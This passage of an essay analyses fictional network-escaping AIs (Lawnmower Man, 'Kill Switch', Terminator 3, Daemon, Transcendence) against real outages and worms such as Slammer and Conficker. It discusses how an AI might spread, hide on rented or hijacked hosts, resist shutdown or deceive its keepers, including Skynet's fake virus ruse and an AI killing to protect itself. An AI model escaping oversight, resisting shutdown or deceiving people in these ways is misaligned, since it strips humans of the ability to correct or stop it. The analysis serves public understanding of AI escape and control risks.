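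In Clarke's story, the mind consists of the telephone network itself and didn't exist until the last connection was made, so it was never confined and has nothing to escape from. Removing it would mean taking the telephone system apart. Clarke doesn't explain why a large number of switches should be enough to make a mind, and Ryan later didn't explain why P-1's storage should be enough either.

Jobe's "birth cry" is so close to Clarke's that Leonard and Everett had probably read the story or heard about it. This is a guess, as Leonard talks about Lanier and King in the oral history but never mentions Clarke. The ringing has a different meaning in the film because Jobe has announced it in advance and wants Angelo to recognize it, whereas Clarke's newborn network doesn't know what it is doing.

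The telephone network had also become a better place for a program to hide. When Clarke wrote, exchanges connected calls with electromechanical switches, which could not store a program. The first large electronic exchange in the United States, controlled by a computer program, opened in New Jersey in 1965. By 1992 computers ran many of the exchanges in rich countries, so a program in the telephone network would at least have had computers to run on.

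Jobe still could not have made every telephone ring at once. Telephone companies built exchanges assuming that most people would not be on the telephone at the same time, so a typical local exchange had enough equipment to serve only a fraction of its lines at any moment. Jobe could have rung the world's telephones in batches, which roughly matches the scene, where one telephone starts ringing after another.

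### The AT&T failure of January 1990

Sixteen months before filming began, a real fault spread through the American telephone network. On the afternoon of January 15, 1990, AT&T's long-distance service began to fail across the country, and it took about nine hours to recover. Around half of all attempted calls didn't go through. Bruce Sterling's book *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992) puts the number of failed calls at about seventy million.

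AT&T routed long-distance calls through 114 large computerized exchanges, and in December it had installed new software on all of them. On January 15 an exchange in New York detected a minor problem in itself. It signaled neighboring exchanges to stop sending calls, reset itself in a few seconds and started passing calls again. When the first of these calls reached a neighboring exchange, that exchange began updating its records to show that New York was back. If a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second, during the update, a mistake in the new software damaged some of the neighboring exchange's data. That exchange detected the damage and reset itself too. When it came back, its own calls did the same to the exchanges around it, and so the resets passed from city to city and back again.

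AT&T had installed the faulty software on all 114 exchanges before the trouble started. Each exchange reset itself as its designers intended, and only ordinary messages about calls traveled between them, not copies of a program. The failure spread because every exchange ran the same program and therefore had the same mistake, just as Morris's worm depended on closely related versions of Unix.

AT&T's engineers stopped the resets by reducing the number of messages between exchanges, so that fewer arrived at the wrong moment, and then went back to the older software. They could do this within hours because AT&T owned every affected machine, knew where each one was and had a working program to replace the faulty one. Angelo would have none of these advantages against Jobe, who could be in any country's exchanges by the time the telephones ring.

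According to Sterling, some investigators at first suspected hackers. The cause was a programming mistake, which disrupted the telephone system far more than any intruder had. People who picked up their telephones could not get through, the reverse of what happens in Clarke's story and Leonard's film, where telephones ring all at once.

### A man instead of a program

In Ryan's and Vinge's stories, a program becomes a mind after it spreads. Jobe already has a mind, and he decides to rule the world before he enters the mainframe. The network extends his reach, but his motives come from years of abuse and the drugs VSI gave him. Because revenge is a familiar motive, the film is much easier to follow than *True Names*, where the reader has to work out why a program that protects computers would want control of Venezuela.

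Jobe's human origin also changes what the story warns about. Minsky worried about machines whose goals go wrong, but nobody gives Jobe a goal. He is dangerous in the way a dictator is, because he has great power and thinks he deserves it. "You need to be led," he tells Angelo, in an exchange quoted on Movie Mistakes. Angelo answers that the technology was meant to improve human communication and that Jobe is "not even human any more." But Jobe's wish to be obeyed is one of the most human things about him, and a computer program would have no obvious reason to share it.

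A human mind can be easier to deal with than a program. Jobe releases Angelo because he is still fond of Peter, and pleading would not have persuaded the Mailman's kernel to do the same. P-1 also spared lives when Gregory's side asked, but a story has to explain a program's feelings, while the audience takes Jobe's for granted.

Angelo knew Jobe as a kind man who mowed lawns and played with the boy next door, but the treatment changed him in a few months. Knowing the person beforehand, Pollack's only assurance about Debby Charteris, is therefore little protection. An uploaded mind could presumably be changed faster, by itself or by anyone with access to the machine.

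The film leaves Jobe's body empty when his mind moves into the mainframe, so the audience accepts that the figure in the computer is Jobe himself. If the mainframe had made a copy and his body had survived, two people would have equal claims to be Jobe, and destroying the one in the computer would not obviously be the same as killing him. *Transcendence* avoids this problem in a similar way, since its scientist, Will Caster, is dying when his colleagues copy his mind.

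### The sequel and the critics

*Lawnmower Man 2: Beyond Cyberspace* (1996), with a new director and mostly new actors, returns Jobe to his physical body. The businessman Jonathan Walker finds him barely alive in the ruins of VSI. Surgeons rebuild his face and amputate his legs. Walker then connects him to a database to help perfect the Chiron Chip, which is supposed to control every other operating system.

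If Jobe was under the rubble, the sequel doesn't explain who rang the telephones at the end of the first film. Copying could explain it, with one Jobe loose in the network and another in a hospital bed, but the sequel ignores the one in the network. Instead of escaping, Jobe stays wired to Walker's equipment and reaches the outside world through the chip Walker is launching, which lets him interfere with bank accounts, cash machines, and water and power supplies. He no longer needs a forgotten line because Walker plans to connect the chip to everything.

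The chip's inventor, Benjamin Trace, has hidden a safeguard in it called Egypt, which limits how much power anyone can take. Jobe has built his virtual city around this routine without knowing what it is for. Trace and his friends provoke him into overreaching, the routine starts, and the city collapses. Jobe returns to the mild person he was before the experiments, and his friends take him home. The emergency stop at Xerox PARC worked for a similar reason, since nothing had damaged the code that carried it out. It is harder to believe that Jobe would leave the routine intact, because he is supposed to be a genius and has had six years to find out what it does.

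The first film earned about $32 million in the United States and Canada, and the sequel $2.4 million. Few critics admired either. SF Encyclopedia's *Lawnmower Man, The* calls the first film's ideas and dialogue "uniformly contemptible" and mocks the suggestion that computer-generated scenery makes people clever. Davis (2025), in *The Lawnmower Man*, finds the first film behind its time in almost every part of filmmaking but interesting as a record of how people then imagined new media. Martin was fonder of it and thought it had found something frightening in an ordinary object, the telephone, since anyone who owns one has already given strangers a way in.

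## Stories from the first decades of the web, 1993 to 2013

Jobe needed a forgotten maintenance line because his laboratory had few connections to the outside. Ten years later, most offices and many homes had an outside connection that stayed on all day. In April 1993 CERN, the European physics laboratory where Tim Berners-Lee had invented the World Wide Web, put its web software in the public domain. The number of computers on the internet grew from about 1.3 million in January 1993 to about 172 million in January 2003.

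A household with a modem typically went online for an hour or so at a time. Cable and DSL connections, which became common from the late 1990s, were faster and stayed on. About 3 percent of American adults had one at home in 2000, and about 70 percent in 2013. Being always connected mattered at least as much as speed to the spread of a program, because an offline computer cannot receive a copy or pass one on. More than 90 percent of personal computers ran some version of Microsoft Windows, so the world came to resemble the country full of IBM 360s in Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1*.

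Criminals hijacked these machines and controlled them over the internet in large groups called botnets, which could send spam or swamp a website with traffic. The owners noticed, at most, that their computers had become slower. P-1 had to falsify its hosts' accounts, but most broadband customers paid a flat monthly fee, so a hidden program added nothing to their bills.

In August 2006, Amazon began renting out computers over the internet for ten cents an hour, each with 1.75 gigabytes of memory. Four of them had more memory than all 20,195 of P-1's systems combined. Customers signed up on a web page with a credit card and never met anyone, so a program with access to money could in principle have rented a host instead of hijacking one. It would have been easier to remove from a rented machine, though, because Amazon knew which account was using each machine and could switch the machine off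 at once, while the owner of a hijacked computer usually didn't know it had been hijacked.

### "Kill Switch": an AI with a street address

Two productions from 1993 were titled *Ghost in the Machine*. One was a film in which a power surge puts a dying murderer's mind into the computer network. The other was an episode of *The X-Files*, a television series about two FBI agents who investigate strange cases. In that episode, an AI runs an office building and kills to protect itself. The science fiction novelists William Gibson and Tom Maddox wrote a later episode, "Kill Switch", which Fox broadcast on February 15, 1998.

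In "Kill Switch", Donald Gelman, a reclusive software pioneer, has written an interlocking set of viruses and released it on the internet so that it could evolve. Fifteen years later it is intelligent. Gelman looks after it with two younger colleagues, the programmer Esther Nairn and the hardware specialist David Markham, until one day it stops responding to them. In the fan transcript at The X Files Transcripts Archive, Nairn describes it as "wildlife loose on the net."

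Gelman writes a virus called the Kill Switch to destroy the AI and tries to send it over the internet, but this takes so long that the AI has time to respond. It telephones several drug dealers and two US marshals and tells each that someone they are looking for is in the diner where Gelman is. Gelman dies in the gunfight that follows. The AI also monitors telephone calls for Nairn's voice and controls an armed military satellite.

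Nairn concludes that someone will have to find the AI's hardware and install the virus by hand. The AI uses so much data that it must have a T3 line, a leased circuit carrying 45 million bits per second, about 800 times as fast as a good home modem of the time. Mulder gets the government's map of these lines and follows one to a derelict chicken farm in Fairfax County, Virginia, where it ends at a trailer packed with computers. The line is paid for by Aleph Industries, a company that appears in no other records. Gibson had left such details of the physical network out of *Neuromancer*, but here they lead Mulder to the AI.

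*Reopening The X-Files* (2012), a review on Tor.com, calls the episode "an old story gussied up with new tech" and objects to an AI on the internet still needing a hardware home base. Nairn says it needs one because it can't hide on the network indefinitely until it learns to disguise itself completely. Speed is a better reason, as it was for P-1. In 1998, a message took roughly 80 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, 800,000 times as long as a computer needed to fetch something from its own memory, so an AI scattered across the internet would have had trouble keeping up a telephone conversation with a drug dealer. It would have made sense for the AI to do most of its thinking in one place and use the network to reach other machines.

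The AI's defeat is less convincing. It captures Mulder and tortures him to get the Kill Switch, a virus it wants to study so that it can vaccinate itself. It then opens its own CD drive for the disc, though reading the disc on a separate machine would have been safer. When Scully puts the disc in, the AI stops aiming the satellite, but Nairn makes it start again, with the trailer as the target. Nairn straps herself into the equipment to upload her mind, and the satellite destroys the trailer, so it's never clear whether the virus alone would have worked.

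Afterwards one of Nairn's favorite insults appears on a friend's computer screen, and the last scene shows a similar trailer in Nebraska. The second trailer is more plausible than the message. A T3 line can carry almost 490 gigabytes a day, so even a program as large as Jobe might have been, at 100 trillion bytes, could have copied itself to Nebraska in seven months and then sent only the changes. Nairn had at most a few minutes, and the line could have carried only about half a CD's worth of data per minute.

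### Slammer

At about 5:30 a.m. Greenwich time on January 25, 2003, a 376-byte worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, began spreading among computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database program or a smaller version of it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated from monitoring data that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of the machines it could infect.

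Researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses in the worm's first half hour. The real total was probably higher, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever contacting the addresses the researchers were watching.

Slammer sent copies of itself to random addresses. Each copy fit in a single packet of 404 bytes, including the headers, and a vulnerable machine ran it as soon as it arrived. Code Red, a worm of about 4 kilobytes that infected more than 359,000 machines on July 19, 2001, took about 37 minutes to double. It was ten times as large as Slammer but some 260 times slower, so size alone can't explain the difference. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later article by the same researchers, explains that Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, while Slammer sent its packets without waiting. Slammer could do this only because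 it fit in one packet, since a program that needs many packets has to get the other machine to receive and assemble them.

Slammer's small size also let it spread even though nearly all of its copies missed. Only about one internet address in 57,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, but during the early growth an infected computer sent copies to an average of 4,000 addresses per second, or about 13 million bits per second. The table shows how long it would take to send one copy of various programs, including Nimda, another worm of 2001, at this rate.

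| Program | Size | Time to send one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Code Red | 4 kilobytes | 2.5 milliseconds |
| Nimda | 60 kilobytes | 37 milliseconds |
| P-1's total memory | 5.8 gigabytes | 1 hour |
| Jobe, at one byte per brain connection | 100 terabytes | 2 years |
| The Mailman | 200 terabytes | 4 years |

A program as large as P-1 could have reached 75,000 hosts in about 16 hours if every copy went straight to a suitable machine and every host could send data at the Slammer worm's rate. Many home connections sent only 128,000 bits per second, so one copy would have taken more than four days. Jobe and the Mailman could not have spread this way, and today's large AI models, at hundreds of gigabytes or more, would take days per copy even at Slammer's rate.

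A large program could get around part of this by first sending a small one to take over the hosts, as the Morris worm did. It could then seize machines in minutes, but the full program would still arrive hours, days or years later, giving administrators time to notice the traffic.

Many sites blocked the Slammer worm's packets within an hour, which relieved the networks, but by then nearly every vulnerable machine was infected. The volume of traffic alone caused flight cancellations, stopped some bank machines from working, and left emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, Washington, without their data-entry terminals. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied the worm, said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the infected machines' hard drives.

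Removing Slammer was easy by comparison because it existed only in memory. Restarting a computer cleared it, and a patch Microsoft had issued six months earlier prevented reinfection. Its constant activity also exposed it. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped after ten minutes, people would have taken hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

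### *Terminator 3*: no central computer

In the first two *Terminator* films, Skynet, the military AI that starts a nuclear war, depends on particular machines. In *The Terminator* (1984), human fighters of the future defeat it by destroying its defense network. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the heroes try to prevent the war by blowing up the laboratory where engineers are developing its processor. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators try to shut it down, and it launches its missiles to stop them.

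*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* reached cinemas in July 2003, five months after the Slammer worm. The worm probably did not inspire the film, because Jonathan Mostow had finished filming the previous September. In the film, a virus is spreading through the world's computers, and the military can't stop it. Senior officers press General Robert Brewster, who is in charge of Skynet, to connect it to the defense systems so that it can remove the virus. He does, and discovers too late that the virus was Skynet. Benford's Sapiro used the same deception when he sold VACCINE against his own VIRUS. Skynet needs the deception because an office computer can't launch a missile, and only Brewster can give it access to the machines that can. The film doesn't explain how Skynet got out of the general's laboratory before he connected it.

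Brewster's daughter Kate and John Connor, the future leader of the human resistance, fly to a bunker to destroy Skynet's core, but find only a fallout shelter with decades-old equipment. Skynet is software running on ordinary computers in offices and student rooms around the world, so it has no core. Brewster, a general, had sent them there as he was dying only to keep them alive.

Writing in *'Terminator 3'* twenty years after the film, Richard Edwards thinks this ending rescues an otherwise mediocre sequel. He credits the writers with recognizing how permanent internet connections had changed the story, and finds the new Skynet much more threatening than a supercomputer in an underground cavern.

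Within weeks, a viewer pointed out on the website Movie Mistakes that the missiles destroy the cities and therefore the computers Skynet runs on, so Skynet destroys itself (Watts, 2003). Another user answered that millions of computers outside the cities would survive. They would, but few would run for long, because ordinary computers need mains electricity and power stations need fuel and staff. Skynet would also lose most of the links between its surviving hosts. To survive its own war, it would need protected computers with their own generators, something like the core that Connor was looking for.

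Ordinary computers could be combined into a powerful one. From 1999, volunteers used their home computers to run SETI@home, a program that searched radio recordings for signs of alien transmissions. By 2002 it averaged about 27 trillion calculations per second, compared with 36 trillion for the world's fastest supercomputer. But each computer worked for hours on a small piece of a recording without needing data from the others. Nobody knows whether a mind could be divided up like that, and the film gives no sign that being spread over millions of homes and offices slows Skynet's thinking.

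### *Daemon*: a plan that outlives its author

Daniel Suarez self-published his novel *Daemon* in 2006, and a commercial publisher reissued it in 2009. The software in the novel has no mind, so Suarez doesn't have to explain how one could be transmitted. Matthew Sobol, a rich and brilliant computer game designer, knows he is dying of brain cancer. Before his death he writes a large collection of programs and, according to the TV Tropes page on *Daemon*, leaves them dormant on machines across the internet. One program monitors the news for his obituary and, when it appears, triggers others, which trigger more.

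A daemon is a computer program that runs in the background until a particular time or event, according to Penguin Random House, the book's publisher. Sobol's programs read headlines for news of events and respond as he arranged. The abstract of a talk that Suarez gave at Microsoft lists programs that move money, recruit people and kill. Equipment that Sobol rigged in advance kills the first victims, two programmers who had worked for him. Later the Daemon hires people, some of whom it finds and tests through Sobol's online games. It talks to them in prerecorded messages and asks simple yes-or-no questions.

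Readers disagree about how intelligent the Daemon is. Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez* calls it "a superbrilliant artificial intelligence," while a reader quoted in P2P Foundation's *Daemon* calls it a relatively simple one. The second description fits the plot better, because the brilliance is Sobol's and he did all his thinking before he died. Mal Warwick on Books also treats the Daemon as a narrow AI but supposes it would need acres of computers. Most of what it does would need very little computing power. A cheap home computer can check a news site for a name, and the human recruits do whatever requires understanding.

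The hardest objection to answer came from Frank Rieger, who interviewed Suarez and called the Daemon "implausibly accurate" and far beyond what programmers could build. Sobol's programs can wait for a headline and choose among prepared responses, so he does not have to predict the future exactly, but he must have thought of every situation that matters. The programs have no response if his opponents do something he never imagined, and anyone who can get a false story into the news can trigger the wrong response. Unlike P-1, the Daemon cannot learn from such a setback and depends on one of its recruits to repair the damage.

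The Daemon is still very hard to remove, because its parts are small enough to copy anywhere and finding one reveals little about the others. It gets into companies' computers and threatens to destroy their data if they try to remove it, so the victims have a reason to leave it alone, as with Haflinger's last worm. Haflinger could have been arrested or persuaded to help, but Sobol is dead and the Daemon has no feelings to appeal to.

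### Conficker

In November 2008, two years after the novel appeared, the Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers through a flaw for which Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier. It created a real network of programs that ended up running without anyone in charge. Later versions also guessed passwords and spread on USB memory sticks, so they could cross an air gap if people carried the sticks across it. Estimates of the network's size in early 2009 ranged from about 9 million to 15 million computers. Nobody could count them exactly, because several machines may share one internet address and one machine may use several.

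Every day each copy calculated the same list of 250 web addresses and looked there for instructions. The operators needed to register only one of the addresses to command the whole botnet. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses first. The operators then released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help block those too. The botnet distributed fake security software and a spam program in April 2009 but did little else, and its operators seem to have abandoned it.

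Six years after its release, the Conficker worm was still on about a million computers, checking for instructions that no longer came. Removing it from one machine took minutes, but the machines had different owners, most of whom saw nothing wrong, and nobody had the authority to clean them all. It probably declined mainly because people bought newer computers.

Cutting Conficker off from its operators made it almost harmless because it could do little without orders. This would not work on Skynet or Gelman's AI, which make their own decisions, and it would only partly work on the Daemon, whose orders come from the news.

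### Switching it off

Conficker supports the ending of *Terminator 3* in one respect, because it showed that a program on millions of privately owned computers can last for years after it becomes widely known. But Conficker was a small program that did little computation. A mind spread over the same machines would constantly have to move large amounts of data between them over slow home connections, which would make it much easier to notice than a worm that checked some web addresses each day.

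The AI in "Kill Switch" had the more practical arrangement, a few well-equipped sites with fast lines. Someone could shut it down by cutting the power at every site, provided they knew about all of them. By 2013 a program could rent such sites instead of building them in trailers, and the company renting them out would have a list. But shutting them down could also cut off the company's other customers. In April 2011 an accidental fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia took popular websites such as Reddit and Quora offline, some for more than a day, though it affected only part of the company's business in one region. If nobody knew which machines held a copy of the program, the only sure way to stop it would be to turn off every computer that might, including those that hospitals and power companies depended on, and keep them off until people had checked each one.

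## Transcendence (2014): a mind that someone connects to the internet

*Transcendence* begins a few years after such a shutdown. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Transcendence Revenge of the cyber tech* (2014) describes an opening scene in which Boston has power and Denver has some telephone service, but the internet is gone and people use laptops as doorstops. The film then goes back five years to show why getting rid of one man's mind did so much damage.

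Warner Bros. released the film on April 18, 2014. It was cinematographer Wally Pfister's directing debut and writer Jack Paglen's first work of science fiction.

### PINN

Will Caster (Johnny Depp) and his wife Evelyn (Rebecca Hall) are AI researchers in Berkeley, California, who have built a nearly self-aware computer called PINN, the "Physically Independent Neural Network". According to the Motion Picture Association's *A Silicon God*, an interview with Paglen, they want it to process all the knowledge in history and eventually join that knowledge to a conscious mind. Despite its name, PINN depends on a particular set of quantum processors.

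In a conference speech that IMDb reproduces, Will says, "Once online, a sentient machine will quickly overcome the limits of biology." As he leaves, a member of Revolutionary Independence From Technology (RIFT) shoots him. Other members attack AI laboratories around the country the same day. Will survives the wound, but the bullet contained polonium, and the radiation will kill him within weeks.

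Evelyn decides to upload Will because another project has already uploaded a monkey. High On Films credits Will with the monkey upload, but Prisco (2014), in *"Transcendence" A Movie Review*, credits one of the researchers RIFT murdered. Prisco is probably right, since he had read a script online and found the film close to it. He adds that RIFT's leader, Bree (Kate Mara), used to work on the monkey team. According to TV Tropes' *Transcendence*, she says that the uploaded monkey "just screamed."

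The Casters' laboratory is locked down, so Evelyn steals PINN's processors and sets them up elsewhere. High On Films says she uses a garage, Prisco says an abandoned warehouse, and the risk researcher Seth Baum, in a review discussed below, says the Casters' home. The home is the least likely, since RIFT later has to kidnap the couple's friend to find out where Evelyn is. That friend, Max Waters (Paul Bettany), helps her record Will's brain. Will dies, the screens stay blank, and the two are giving up when a question appears in text: is anyone there?

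### Two people and an air gap

The equipment has no connection to the outside, so somebody has to make one for Will. Jobe, by contrast, got out through a line that his jailer had overlooked.

Almost at once, the uploaded Will asks for a processor three times as powerful and a connection to the internet, so that he can reach financial markets and educational databases. Max cuts him off mid-sentence and shuts down the computer. The Will he knew was never so pushy, and Max suspects that the program is really PINN with an imitation of Will on top. Evelyn is furious and throws Max out.

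Max has little evidence for his view, and Evelyn has no better evidence for hers. A copy that remembered their whole marriage would pass any quiz she could set, whether or not it was Will. Later Joseph Tagger (Morgan Freeman), an old colleague, asks the machine to prove that it is self-aware, and it asks whether he can prove that he is. Will may be joking, as TV Tropes assumes, but PINN had given the same answer before the upload. To learn much, Evelyn would have had to watch the machine's behavior for weeks or months, and the air gap would have given her that time.

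While Max was in the room, the air gap had a safeguard similar to the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which neither of two officers can act alone. He could switch the machine off and would have noticed a cable. After he left, Evelyn, a widow who wanted her husband back, was the only person guarding the air gap.

RIFT kidnaps Max outside a bar, finds out where Evelyn is working and comes to destroy the machine. Before they arrive, Evelyn connects it to the internet by satellite and leaves. Grantland's *Nano Tech* quotes an exchange in which she asks Will where he is going and he answers, "Everywhere."

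The confined machine in Vinge's 1993 essay had to devise advice clever enough to trick its keepers, but Will simply asks to be connected to the internet. One keeper refuses, and an armed gang then gives the other a reason to agree within minutes.

### A few minutes of satellite time

A satellite dish was a slow way for Will to escape. Home satellite services in 2014 uploaded at most about 3 million bits per second. If Will took up 100 trillion bytes, the estimate used earlier for Jobe, uploading him would have taken more than eight years. In ten minutes, he could have sent 225 megabytes, about a third of what a music CD holds.

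Evelyn could have saved him without connecting him to the internet. If she had copied him onto hard drives and put them in the trunk of her car, she could have let RIFT smash the machine. A mind of that size would fit on 25 ordinary 4-terabyte drives, which together weigh about 17 kilograms. Writing to all 25 at once would take around seven and a half hours, so she would have had to make the copy before RIFT came.

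The hardware at the other end is a bigger problem than the speed. Will runs on quantum processors, and almost no computer on the internet in 2014 had one. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer, but with the methods now known, each added quantum bit can double the work. If Will's mind needed PINN's processors, he could have stored himself on other people's machines but not thought there, and if it didn't, Evelyn had no need to steal them. Ryan avoided this problem in *The Adolescence of P-1* by making every computer an IBM 360.

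The film also skips the break-ins that must follow, though they were plausible. Eleven days before the film's general release, researchers announced Heartbleed, a mistake in a widely used encryption program that let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords. It affected around half a million websites that people had thought secure.

### What the internet adds to a mind

Paglen's wife is a computer scientist who worked on language processing as a student at New York University. In the Writers Guild of America's *Finding Transcendence*, he says that years of talking with her and her friends gave him the idea that a computer might become conscious when a person uploads himself into it. He assumed, as some theorists do, that consciousness is a pattern of electrical signals that people could map and reproduce.

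Paglen told the Motion Picture Association that a mind, once uploaded, might expand into the internet and use all the processing power there to multiply its intelligence. "That's really where he becomes immortal," he said.

The part about immortality is right if it means Will becomes very hard to kill. In Evelyn's hideout he depends on one set of stolen processors and one power supply, but once he is connected to the internet, he has copies in places nobody has listed.

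The gain in intelligence is more doubtful. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the IBM 360, pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. If one percent of Will's thinking has to be done one step at a time, a billion computers can make him at most 100 times as fast as one computer could. Delays between the machines would reduce that further. More processors would let him do many separate things at once, such as trading shares while designing a hospital, and much of what he does in the film is like this.

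### Brightwood

The mind starts by raising money, and within 24 hours a company in Evelyn's name makes $38 million on the markets. Amazon charged ten cents an hour per machine when it began renting out computers. At that price, $38 million would rent more than 43,000 machines for a year, over twice as many as P-1 controlled.

Will instead sends Evelyn to Brightwood, a dying desert town, where they build a data center over the next two years. *Transcendence (2014)*, an article about the shooting of the film, describes the center as a mostly underground complex from which Will merges with "every hard drive in the world." Evelyn hires local people to build it. Will needs her for the construction as much as for the satellite link, because a program can't own a company, sign a contract or buy land.

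A town could still be useful to Will even though he can already go everywhere on the internet. Like P-1 and the AI in "Kill Switch", he would think faster with his machines close together, and he wouldn't have to hide on machines he owns.

Brightwood gets its power from a field of solar panels. The crew built 75 and used computer graphics to extend the field to the horizon. A large data center of the time used about 30 million watts, and a typical desert panel averaged around 60 watts over day and night, so Will would need about half a million panels, plus batteries. That may be more than the film shows. The panels make him independent of the power company but also give his enemies a target.

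Will has by now used the network to gain money and land. He then develops nanoparticles, machines too small to see, that can repair almost anything, including people. According to TV Tropes, RIFT spreads leaflets accusing the data center of experimenting on people, and two men then beat a local worker called Martin nearly to death. Will uses the nanoparticles to heal him, makes him much stronger and connects his brain to the network. Sick people start coming to Brightwood for treatment. Treated patients can still act for themselves, but they also become hosts for Will, who can speak through them and make them move together.

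Paglen was thinking of Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology looks like magic. Paglen, whose mother is an Episcopal priest, also had in mind how people responded to Jesus healing the sick and raising the dead. The comparison suits the story's theme, but it also spares him from explaining how the technology works. The AI researcher Barney Pell thought the film's self-organizing particles might break the laws of physics.

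### A virus he has to accept

Tagger visits Brightwood with an FBI agent, Donald Buchanan (Cillian Murphy), and they conclude that Will is building an army. Buchanan considers shutting down the internet and cutting power to every networked drive on Earth. Even that would not be enough, because Will has begun releasing self-replicating nanoparticles that spread on the wind and in water, including rain.

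Max, who has come to share RIFT's view after a long captivity, proposes a virus that would destroy everything containing Will's code. RIFT gets the code by shooting Martin and shutting him in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Cut off from Will, Martin can't heal and dies. Evelyn has become frightened of Will, partly because he monitors her hormones without asking. She offers to carry the virus in her blood and ask Will to upload her, so that he will take it in along with her mind.

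Will, who has built himself a human body, sees at once that she is carrying the virus. The army shells the solar field and fatally wounds Evelyn. Bree threatens to shoot Max unless Will accepts the virus. Will says he has enough power left to either heal Evelyn or upload the virus. Evelyn asks him to save Max, and Will uploads the virus. He and Evelyn die together, and networks and power fail around the world.

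The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Transcendence* argues that Will must have been complicit in his own death, since he expected the attack and could surely have found a way to survive it. He certainly had a choice, but he didn't need to believe, as the Encyclopedia suggests he might have, that people are better off without advanced AI. He wanted to save a friend, and his wife had asked him to. It is harder to accept that he would run out of electricity because somebody blew up his solar panels, when he had copies of himself in every computer in the world.

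The scale of the damage makes more sense. In *True Names*, the fight to defeat the Mailman also wrecked networks and caused a depression, because it used up the world's computing power. In *Transcendence*, Will's code is mixed into other people's systems, so a virus that erases his code erases theirs too. The machines themselves would be intact, though, and companies keep copies of their software on offline tapes and discs, so they should have been able to reinstall much of it within months. The film doesn't mention that a disconnected drive could also hold a piece of Will that the virus couldn't reach, which would be a reason to check those drives before rebuilding the internet.

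A little of Will survives. He had once put copper mesh around the garden in Berkeley so that no telephone signal could disturb Evelyn. Max finds her sunflowers blooming behind it, and a drop of water from a petal cleans a puddle of oil. TV Tropes correctly points out that a fence with no roof can't keep out radio signals. But the idea behind the scene is sound, because the nanoparticles survive where nothing could reach them over a network.

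### Complaints about the logic

Critics mostly disliked the film. Michael Atkinson, in the BFI magazine *Sight & Sound* (2014), complained of "vast plot holes and superhuman leaps of logic," citing a software virus that people administer by injection. He thought the film's larger worry about universal connection might hold up better than its details. ScriptShadow, a screenplay review site, could not see why the government sends one FBI agent to deal with a fortress that supposedly threatens the world.

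Prisco, who thinks uploading is possible and desirable, found the film thoughtful and better than most science fiction. He objected mainly to its present-day setting (Paglen had joked that the story took place "next Thursday"), which could make viewers think uploading was imminent.

### Baum on the attackers

Seth Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilization. In *Film Review*, Baum (2014) treats the plot as a series of decisions and asks which were right.

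Several of Baum's questions concern RIFT, whose actions keep bringing about what it fears. If it had not shot Will, or had killed him immediately, nobody would have uploaded him. The raid on the hideout makes Evelyn hurry to connect him to the internet. Later RIFT posts a video of a man whom Will has strengthened, expecting the public to be horrified, but volunteers come forward asking for the same. Baum thinks professional law enforcement could probably have done better each time.

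This is convincing about the shooting. It gave Evelyn her motive, and according to TV Tropes the attacks also brought the Casters research that other laboratories had kept to themselves. The raid probably mattered less. Evelyn had just thrown out the only person who objected to connecting Will, and she was alone with the uploaded mind, which wanted to go online. She might well have agreed within days anyway, so RIFT's raid may mainly have brought the escape forward.

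The police had a good reason to visit Evelyn, since she was hiding stolen processors. But a police car outside could have frightened her as much as RIFT did. To stop her from connecting the mind to the internet, the police would have had to know about the satellite dish and disable it before they knocked.

Baum also warns that launching an AI may be irreversible. Evelyn, Max and the others change their minds about Will, but they can get rid of him only because he agrees. Will takes two years to become powerful, and many writers expect a real AI to do so faster. Baum writes that society might have only one chance to get such an AI right.

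The film contains two launches, uploading Will's mind and connecting it to the internet, and only the second is irreversible. The upload could not wait because Will was dying, but Max undid it for a while by switching off the computer. Baum blames the bullet for leaving no time to reflect. The bullet forced the upload, but there was no hurry to connect Will to the internet until RIFT arrived, so Evelyn could have taken her time testing him offline.

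### Baum on ending Will

Baum's most interesting question is whether the characters should have destroyed Will, given that it cost the world its internet and perhaps all its electronics. He lists seven considerations:

- Civilization probably needs electronics, including the internet, to create a desirable AI, settle space and achieve other things of great value.
- Without them, it can last no more than about a billion years, and only on Earth.
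- With them, it can settle space and last many orders of magnitude longer.
- Will was an AI himself and was moving toward such achievements.
- He appears to be sentient and happy, though nobody can know.
- He makes changes that most people would call good, such as curing the sick and cleaning up the environment.
- With this record, he would more likely than not have gone on doing good.

Baum concludes that destroying Will was wrong if the loss of electronics is permanent, because it confines humanity to Earth forever, but right if the loss is temporary, because it gives people time to think and a vivid memory of what can happen.

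Let a long and good future in space be worth 1 and a future confined to Earth 0.001, and let *p* be the chance that Will brings about the good future. Suppose the loss is permanent and the worst Will could do is end human history, worth 0. Then the characters should keep him whenever *p* is above 0.001, and Baum hardly needs his claim that Will would probably stay good, because the future in space is worth so much more than the one on Earth. If Will could instead create something as bad as the good future is good, worth −1, such as suffering on the same scale, then *p* has to be above 0.5005, and the argument depends on whether Will is more likely than not to stay good.

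The evidence for Will's good intentions is two years of good behavior. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program with bad intentions would also have cured the sick while it still needed people to leave it alone. Will's kindness was also a late addition. ScriptShadow remembered a version of the script in which Will's strengthened followers throw tanks around, but in the finished film they always stop before a fight.

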